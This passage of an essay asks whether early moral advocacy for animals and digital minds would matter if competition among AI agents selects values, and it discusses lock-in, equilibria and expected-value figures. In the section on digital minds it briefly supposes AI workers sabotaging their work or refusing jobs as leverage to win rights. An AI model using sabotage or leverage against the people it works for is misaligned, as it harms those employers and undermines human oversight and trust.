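Compassion for the powerless could still survive as a by-product of selection for a correlated trait. Across all the agents that Pilgrim and colleagues tested, accuracy and the amount written had a correlation of 0.82, which is why charging for tokens also lowered accuracy. Similarly, if the same dispositions make an AI kind to its partners and to animals, selection for kindness to partners could preserve kindness to animals. This would only work if the link were hard to break, and the fact that people love dogs but eat pigs suggests that it isn't.

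*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) offers weak evidence that broad concern can compete. It simulated hunter-gatherer societies of language-model agents with different moral outlooks, in 20 runs across four settings. Agents with a universal or reciprocal morality had the most stable outcomes, and selfish agents did badly. How demanding it was to make moral judgments affected which outlook won. But survival depended mainly on cooperation and mutual help, so the result provides little evidence about concern for beings that can never help in return.

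### Farmed animals, wild animals and digital minds

Farmed animals can't bargain or retaliate. A hen, for example, can't withhold her eggs until she gets more space. A farmer has a financial reason to keep her healthy enough to lay, but not to spend more on her than the extra eggs are worth. Any further protection has to come from voters, shoppers or others who care about her, and lasts only while they have power of their own.

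Competition could still end the suffering of laying hens by accident. AI workers don't eat eggs, and if manufacturers developed a cheaper substitute for the remaining human customers, egg farms might close without people caring any more about hens.

Wild animals have even less to offer. Few people profit from making them suffer, but the animals occupy land and depend on sunlight that growing firms could use. Unrestrained growth would probably leave very few wild animals. Most people would regard that as a disaster, though someone who believes most wild lives contain more suffering than happiness might not.

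Some digital minds could do much better. An AI worker that can negotiate could refuse a job, warn other workers about a bad employer or sabotage its work. Powerful AIs might also support rules that protect weaker ones as a kind of insurance, because they could become weak themselves. (No AI has much reason to fear becoming a hen.)

But a worker gains little by threatening an employer that can replace it with another copy in seconds. Employers could also choose workers that never complain, and competition might then favour those that suffer quietly over those that bargain.

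Programs inside larger systems, which Tomasik calls "suffering subroutines", are in a worse position than AI workers because they may be unable to communicate with anyone. AI workers could win rights through bargaining while the subroutines they run gain none. Protecting the subroutines would take someone who cares about them and has the means to act.

### Life among pure competitors

Bostrom feared that competition could eliminate consciousness. Carlsmith thinks a world full of his growth-loving "locusts" might be less bleak than that. Locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent. Consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself and reflect on its own states, though nobody knows whether it does. If so, locusts would be conscious too.

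An audience member suggested to Carlsmith that the most efficient locust might be a mindless blight that a superintelligence releases in each new galaxy. Carlsmith replied that a blight would eventually need intelligence if it faced clever rivals, but he agreed that something unintelligent could win for a while.

Carlsmith is more doubtful about other goods. Locusts want things, and getting what one wants might bring pleasure, but he finds this harder to believe than the case for consciousness. Good design seems to make a gazelle beautiful, and some people hope this holds generally, but he doesn't find well-designed missiles very beautiful. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but he doubts that this would extend to kindness towards the weak. A competitive world might at least be varied, with strategies constantly changing as they do in ecosystems.

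The general reason for doubt is that strong optimisation for one thing tends to separate it from the things that used to accompany it. Power and goodness may often go together today, but if agents spent millions of years searching for ways to gain power, they would probably find many that involve nothing good. Another questioner asked whether such a world might contain valuable things humans have never thought of. Carlsmith said it might, but that any specific good is unlikely to appear by chance.

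Someone else objected that market competition rewards goodness, since firms have to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve those who can pay. For example, a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser could both gain from trade in a world with no conscious beings.

Overall, he thinks a locust world might be acceptable, though it would still have wars. He compares it to nature today, which some people see as a mixture of good and bad and others don't like at all. He also thinks unrestrained competition could turn out to be terrible, and that this is plausible enough that nobody should simply let it happen.

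For someone mainly concerned with suffering, the survival of consciousness would not clearly be good news. If minds had to be conscious to compete, and compassion for the weak gave them no advantage, the world could be full of beings that suffer and have almost no one to help them. An unconscious economy would waste everything good that its resources could have produced, but it would contain no suffering.

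Ending competition would not necessarily end suffering. Tomasik points out that a united civilisation might run simulations of evolution on an enormous scale and recreate the misery of wild animals in them. Its programs might also still learn through something like pain, though without rivals it would have less need to make them learn as fast as possible. He is generally more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, but thinks it would still be far from ideal.

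## Would early moral advocacy still matter?

If competition gives agents no reason to care about the powerless, campaigns for animals and digital minds may achieve nothing that lasts. The argument is that competition will determine which values agents hold in the long run, regardless of how many agents held them at the start, and that advocacy can affect the long run only by changing those starting numbers.

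The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade its members to have children, show how this could happen. Tomasik mentions them as a rare case of selection acting strongly on human values today. Shakers could replace themselves only by converting outsiders. Doubling the number of converts in one generation would have doubled the number of Shakers for a while, but it would not have made celibacy any easier to pass on to the next generation.

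Advocates usually assume that early values matter. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has argued for expanding the moral circle partly on the ground that the kind of civilisation humanity creates seems to depend heavily on its moral values. According to Baumann, moral advocacy matters only if campaigns increase the number of people who hold a value, those people act better because of it, and human values have a non-negligible influence on the future. Baumann expects all three conditions to hold, but concedes that "it's conceivable that e.g. Darwinian competition or uncontrolled AI renders moral advocacy futile".

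Someone can accept that competition is powerful and still reject the conclusion. The simplest reason for doing so is timing.

### Freezing before or after selection

*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) describes two ways values could stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and impose its values permanently, or decentralised competition in a stable environment could settle on the fittest values. Hanson criticises MacAskill for conflating the two. They are nearly opposites for an advocate, because a campaign might influence who takes over and what they want, but it can't change which values are fittest.

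A freeze can also come too late. Humanity might eventually get a chance to stop competition and choose its future, but Assadi notes that competition may by then have changed the values of the people choosing, in which case the freeze would preserve the values that had won.

In the economy of AI workers, suppose that concern for programs that suffer slows its holders' growth by 1% a year, and that a campaign raises their share from 10% to 20% before competition begins. At some later date, all agents freeze their values and shares.

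| Years of selection before the freeze | Final share without the campaign | Final share with the campaign | Permanent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 50 | 6.3% | 13.2% | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 3.9% | 8.4% | 4.5 points |
| 500 | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.09 points |

Nobody knows when a freeze would happen. If there is a 1% chance of one each year, the average wait is a century, but the expected permanent gain is still about 5.6 points, because an early freeze would preserve much more of the gain than a late one. If the disadvantage is 10% a year, the expected gain falls to about 1.1 points.

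MacAskill expects the opportunity to freeze values to come soon. In the Forethought essay, he compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot, so past upheaval is weak evidence that upheaval will continue. He also thinks AI could compress the relevant inventions into years or decades, which seems encouraging for advocates.

Selection is also faster in a fast-growing economy, so an earlier freeze doesn't necessarily preserve more of the campaign's gain. Suppose concern always reduces its holders' growth rate by a fifth, and the indifferent agents' resources grow a thousandfold before the freeze. That takes about 138 years at 5% a year and 14 years at 50%, but the campaign's permanent gain is about 3.2 points in both cases.

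A freeze might not preserve everyone's share, either. If one person takes over, it matters only whether that person cares about digital minds. MacAskill thinks likely dictators are unusually prone to sadism, narcissism and psychopathy. Doubling the number of people who care about digital minds probably wouldn't double the chance that the dictator is one of them. Advocates who expect a takeover would do better to focus on the few people who might end up in control, though they may be the hardest to persuade.

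Advocates should not necessarily want an early freeze, because an immediate one would hold the concerned agents at 10% forever. In passages that Hanson quotes, MacAskill recommends making as much moral progress as possible before any lock-in, ideally by spending centuries on a "long reflection" in which people work out what a good society would be. Hanson replies that any authority able to hold back competition for that long could itself lock in values, and he guesses that this would make values converge much faster than competition alone would.

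How long to wait before the freeze depends on whether the concerned agents would gain more each year from persuasion than they would lose to selection. Americans' odds of opposing same-sex marriage fell by about 10% a year as opinion shifted, and a shift that fast would easily outweigh a 1% selective disadvantage. Waiting would help the concerned agents if other AI agents were as open to argument as those Americans, but if nobody could persuade them, each year of waiting would make the eventual freeze worse.

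### Competition with several stable outcomes

Even endless competition may not erase the effects of its starting conditions. The essay that gave a 30% chance of continuing competition argues that future agents will mostly have to adapt to one another, so what succeeds will depend on what others do. There may then be many Nash equilibria, where no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

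Suppose every AI firm refuses to deal with firms that lack a certificate showing that their programs don't suffer, and with anyone who breaks this rule. The certificate costs 2% of a firm's income. A firm that drops it saves 2% but loses all its customers. In an economy where nobody asks for certificates, a firm that buys one loses 2%. Competition would keep either arrangement in place, so an early campaign that determines which one forms could have a very long-lasting effect.

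Evolution has left many such traces. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and create a blind spot where they leave the eye. Octopus eyes have no blind spot. Hundreds of millions of years of selection have not removed the vertebrate blind spot, presumably because no small change would remove it.

*What We Owe the Future* (MacAskill, 2022) adds that the starting point can matter a great deal even if there is only one stable outcome, as long as evolution takes long enough to reach it. Selection could take anywhere from a few years to several thousand years to undo a doubling of the concerned agents' share, depending on the size of their competitive disadvantage.

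Hanson allows for several equilibria, but warns in *On Evolved Values* that a desirable one might drift towards other values. The certificates could easily drift in this way. Inspectors can't observe suffering directly, so they might test whether programs report it, and firms could then train their programs not to report it. Everyone would still demand certificates, even though they no longer protected anyone.

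Stable arrangements also compete with one another. Firms in a region that requires certificates have no reason to change, but the region's share of the whole economy will probably shrink. Early advocacy can have a permanent effect only if the arrangement survives this competition too, perhaps because the region can defend itself or because everyone has adopted the same rule.

Competition between values may never settle on a winner. Carlsmith argues that the competitive landscape contains loops, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such loops contradict the idea that the fittest values simply win, but they offer advocates very little help. If A is the type that cares about digital minds, more As at the start means fewer Bs, and so more Cs, which then displace the As. An early campaign would change the future, but no one could say in which direction. Carlsmith also mentions local maxima,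 which are strategies that no small change would improve, even though a very different strategy would do better. These are more promising for advocates, at least if AI designers improve their systems in small steps.

An advocate also needs a particular value to last. People have inherited many traits from distant ancestors, but nobody watching those ancestors could have predicted which traits would survive. MacAskill's example of the American founders has a similar weakness. The founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted over two centuries, and if the United States is first to superintelligence and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have steered the very long-term future. But liberal institutions may have helped the country grow powerful, which protecting hens is unlikely to do.

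### Averaging over possible futures

Tomasik said in 2013 that our values will very likely be lost to entropy or Darwinian forces, but that a singleton able to preserve its goals might arise within a few centuries. Even without one, distant regions of space might be able to keep their own values. On this view, advocacy would matter in the futures where values last, and advocates don't need to know beforehand whether they are in one.

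Suppose there is a 30% chance that values freeze early, a 30% chance that they remain path-dependent and a 40% chance that competition selects them. Suppose also that a campaign would do 5 units of good if values freeze, 2 if they are path-dependent and 0.1 under selection. Its expected effect is 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 2.14. If selection were impossible and the other two futures equally likely, the expected effect would be 3.5. A 40% chance of selection therefore reduces the campaign's expected effect by about 39%.

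| Chance of selection | Expected effect of the campaign | Share of the effect without selection |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.23 | 92% |
| 40% | 2.14 | 61% |
| 75% | 0.95 | 27% |
| 90% | 0.44 | 13% |
| 98% | 0.17 | 5% |

The discount is nearly total only for someone almost certain both that competition will select values and that it will lead to the same outcome wherever it starts. Few people could justify such certainty. The 8% in the table is the lower bound from the earlier illustration with Assadi's three barriers, and at that level selection hardly matters.

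These figures probably overstate the effect of advocacy. If a third of the futures with a freeze get it only after selection is complete, the expected effect falls from 2.14 to 1.65. Values may also drift for reasons unrelated to competition, so the baseline of 3.5 may be too high. Christiano has guessed that persuading another 10% of the world to share his values would raise the value of the future by less than 1% through its effect on far-future values. That is a much larger discount than a 40% chance of selection implies.

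Even a moderate discount can change what someone should do, because other work may be most useful in exactly the cases where advocacy fails. Suppose that promoting treaties to restrain competition does 1 unit of good if values freeze or are path-dependent, and 4 units under selection. With the original chances, its expected effect is 2.2 units, slightly more than advocacy's. If selection were impossible, advocacy would do three and a half times as much good as promoting treaties.

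How moral advocacy compares with preventing human extinction depends on how much someone values a future in which humanity survives. For someone who cares only about how much of the future the concerned agents control, increasing the chance of survival by 1% is worth exactly as much as increasing those agents' share by 1%. Selection reduces the value of both by the same proportion, so it gives no reason to switch from one to the other. Tomasik guessed that an organisation with a budget of millions of dollars would be lucky to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1%, but could perhaps win 1% to 10% more supporters for a rare value.

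Most people think survival has some value whoever wins. In MacAskill's example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and gets a future 10% as good as possible. Making that future one percentage point better is worth eight times as much as making survival one percentage point more likely. If there is a 40% chance that competition erases the improvement but leaves the value of survival unchanged, the ratio falls to 4.8. Improving the future is still the better choice unless a percentage point of improvement is nearly five times harder to achieve than a percentage point of survival.

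### Influencing whether competition continues

Advocacy may also influence the future even if it leaves no lasting supporters and the distribution of values later returns to an equilibrium. Baumann argues that it creates more altruists who can help shape pivotal events in the coming decades, including the development of advanced AI. Some of these altruists might help decide whether governments or treaties restrain competition.

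A campaign's new supporters could help bring about an early freeze, which could be worth more than the campaign's direct effect. Someone who is certain that competition will select values unless people intervene might expect only 0.1 units of good from the campaign directly. If, under a freeze, raising the concerned agents' share from 10% to 20% does 5 units of good, then holding 20% is worth about 10 units at the same rate. If the new supporters create a 2% chance of an early freeze, that adds about 0.2 units, twice the direct effect.

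A 2% chance is a lot to expect from one campaign. Assadi doubts that leaders could stop value erosion if competition shapes history more than they do, and suspects that even the best reasonable effort would reduce this risk less than it would reduce more acute risks. The indirect argument is therefore weakest when competition has more influence than leaders, which is when advocates most need it.

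Early moral advocacy still has some value, because leaders' decisions could matter a great deal at a few moments, such as when countries first agree on rules for settling space, even if they matter very little in most years. But people who care about animals won't necessarily support restraining competition at such a moment, or know how to do it. Baumann admits that better values don't reliably produce better actions, and gives the example of animal rights advocates who want to preserve wilderness despite the suffering of wild animals. If the aim is to restrain competition, recruiting people who already want to work on that seems more efficient than promoting compassion broadly and hoping that some of the people persuaded will take up the work.

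Baumann also suggests that the effect of early advocacy could grow, because new activists persuade others. The history of democracy, feminism and anti-racism suggests that values needn't return to where they started. Under selection, however, the habit of persuading others also has to survive. An early campaign could have a lasting effect by founding an institution that wins new converts in every generation, but the institution would need money and staff for as long as competition continued.

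### Good done in the meantime

The argument for futility depends heavily on counting only lasting effects. If a campaign persuades a country to ban cages, the hens kept out of them have better lives whatever happens in a thousand years. Similarly, if concerned agents spare a program from suffering in the first century of an AI economy, later selection can't undo that.

The benefits can grow while the concerned agents' share shrinks. If the campaign means they start with 20 units instead of 10, and their resources grow by 4% a year, they will have an extra 546 units after a century, more than five times the original economy.

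This depends on growth continuing. If the economy stops growing after a century but selection continues, the concerned agents start to lose resources as well as share. Indifferent agents also run more suffering programs as they grow, so total suffering may rise throughout. Every spared program is a success for someone who wants to prevent as much suffering as possible, but a campaigner who hoped to shape most of the future will have achieved only a tiny fraction of that, since nearly all the programs that will ever exist may run after selection has finished.

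### Making concern cheap

Advocates could also try to reduce how much people must give up to act on moral concern. Baumann points out that even a little concern can prevent a lot of suffering. Most people care only slightly about farm animals, but societies still require slaughterhouses to stun them and have passed basic welfare laws, which together prevent a large fraction of the suffering that would otherwise occur. Factory farming remains horrific, so a little concern is not enough to prevent all of it. Concern also has to be consistent, because caring deeply about dogs does not help pigs.

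Measures that slow growth only slightly have a further advantage, because selection works against them more slowly. Suppose that, thanks to a quick test for suffering, concern reduced an agent's growth by a hundredth instead of a fifth. At a normal growth rate of 5%, the disadvantage would drop from 1% a year to 0.05%, and selection would need about 1,600 years instead of 81 to undo the doubling of the concerned agents' share. A law requiring everyone in a territory to use the test would slow the territory's growth by a similarly small amount. If the territory began equal in size to an unregulated rival, its share of their combined resources would take about 2,000 years to fall to 27%.

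But even a law that imposes little burden needs someone to pass and enforce it. Indifferent agents have no reason to run a test voluntarily, even if it takes very few resources, and an economy in which almost nobody cares may not keep a law that imposes any burden. A small disadvantage also adds up if competition lasts long enough.

The best case is a technology that removes the disadvantage, such as a digital worker that doesn't suffer, learns just as quickly and uses slightly less power. Baumann thinks concern for animals is already speeding up the development of cultivated meat, and concern for digital minds could prompt similar research. The resulting knowledge would remain even if everyone who had advocated for the research disappeared.

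Such a design may not exist, though. If it does, firms looking for cheaper workers might find it without encouragement, in which case advocacy would only have sped up the discovery. The research would matter most for designs that cost about the same as existing ones, because firms would have little commercial reason to look for them, but also little reason to abandon them once they were standard.

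### Successors worth having

People could also try to create AI systems whose own lives would be valuable, instead of systems that must always serve human values. The essay on continuing competition recommends this because such successors could change a lot and still be worth having. It compares the task to raising children. Parents can't foresee every problem their children will face, but they can pass on knowledge and values that help them cope.

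Accurate emulations of human brains would qualify, but the author doubts that anyone can produce them before other AI systems reach human ability. Engineers might instead try to copy only the morally relevant features of the brain. The author guesses that a future controlled by AIs shaped by competition, much as we were, would on average be 10% as good as one controlled by humans, and hopes that careful design could improve on this. Delaying the deployment of advanced AI would give researchers more time to find out how.

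However, competition would act on the new systems too. If it removes concern for digital minds from the existing population, it could also remove joy or curiosity from that population's successors. Good initial design would then have a lasting effect only if the outcome remains path-dependent, which again raises the question of whether there are several stable outcomes.

An agent's own welfare may be easier to preserve than its concern for others. Agents with power have reason to look after themselves, so minds that could be happy and controlled their own resources might not need anyone's compassion, but hens and powerless programs would need it. Perfect emulations of typical people could be as indifferent to them as typical people are now. Advocates would still have to persuade the designers of such minds to include concern for other beings before the designs spread.

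### Advocacy as a contest

Christiano's best-known objection to advocacy doesn't depend on competitive selection. In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) calls the idea that advocacy can change long-term social values "far-fetched", but his main claim is that success would not be particularly desirable. As Baumann explains the argument, spreading values is often a zero-sum game. If one group campaigns for its values, others campaign for opposing ones, and everyone spends money without changing the outcome, so it would be better for all of them to abstain.

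The objection is strongest in futures where advocacy works best. If values and shares freeze permanently, each percentage point the concerned agents gain is one that others lose forever. If competition later selects the same values regardless of advocacy, neither side can permanently take anything from the other, and the remaining, milder objection is that their campaigns mostly waste money.

Baumann replies that values are rarely exact opposites. Nobody wants to minimise everyone's welfare, and most people who don't care about animals lose little if others start to. Campaigns for animals therefore seem less likely to provoke a countermovement than the anti-gay campaigns of the Westboro Baptist Church. Advocacy also gives people arguments that help them work out what they believe, which is good for every side. It is a problem for cooperation only where it promotes a value without helping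 anyone to think. Political groups already have a workable way to handle disagreement, which is to promote their own priorities and later compromise, for instance in a parliament.

This is convincing for advocacy that consists of argument, but less so for advocacy that seeks binding rules. A person can ignore a neighbour's vegetarianism, but a firm that has to shut down its most profitable programs loses money and has good reason to campaign against the rule. The lack of organised opposition to concern for digital minds may simply show that the concern hasn't yet cost anyone much.

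Tomasik at first resisted Christiano's argument and later accepted much of it. He now thinks groups with different values should look for compromises that benefit them all, but he still thinks people should welcome logical arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they care about.

A truce between advocates would also leave hens and suffering programs without representatives. These beings don't run campaigns, so they have nothing to offer in exchange for someone else's restraint. If every movement stopped trying to persuade people, those with power would keep whatever values they already had. Hens would do better if animal advocates agreed to campaign less in return for enforceable welfare rules. But nobody would offer that bargain to a movement too small to cause trouble, so the advocates would first have to win more supporters.
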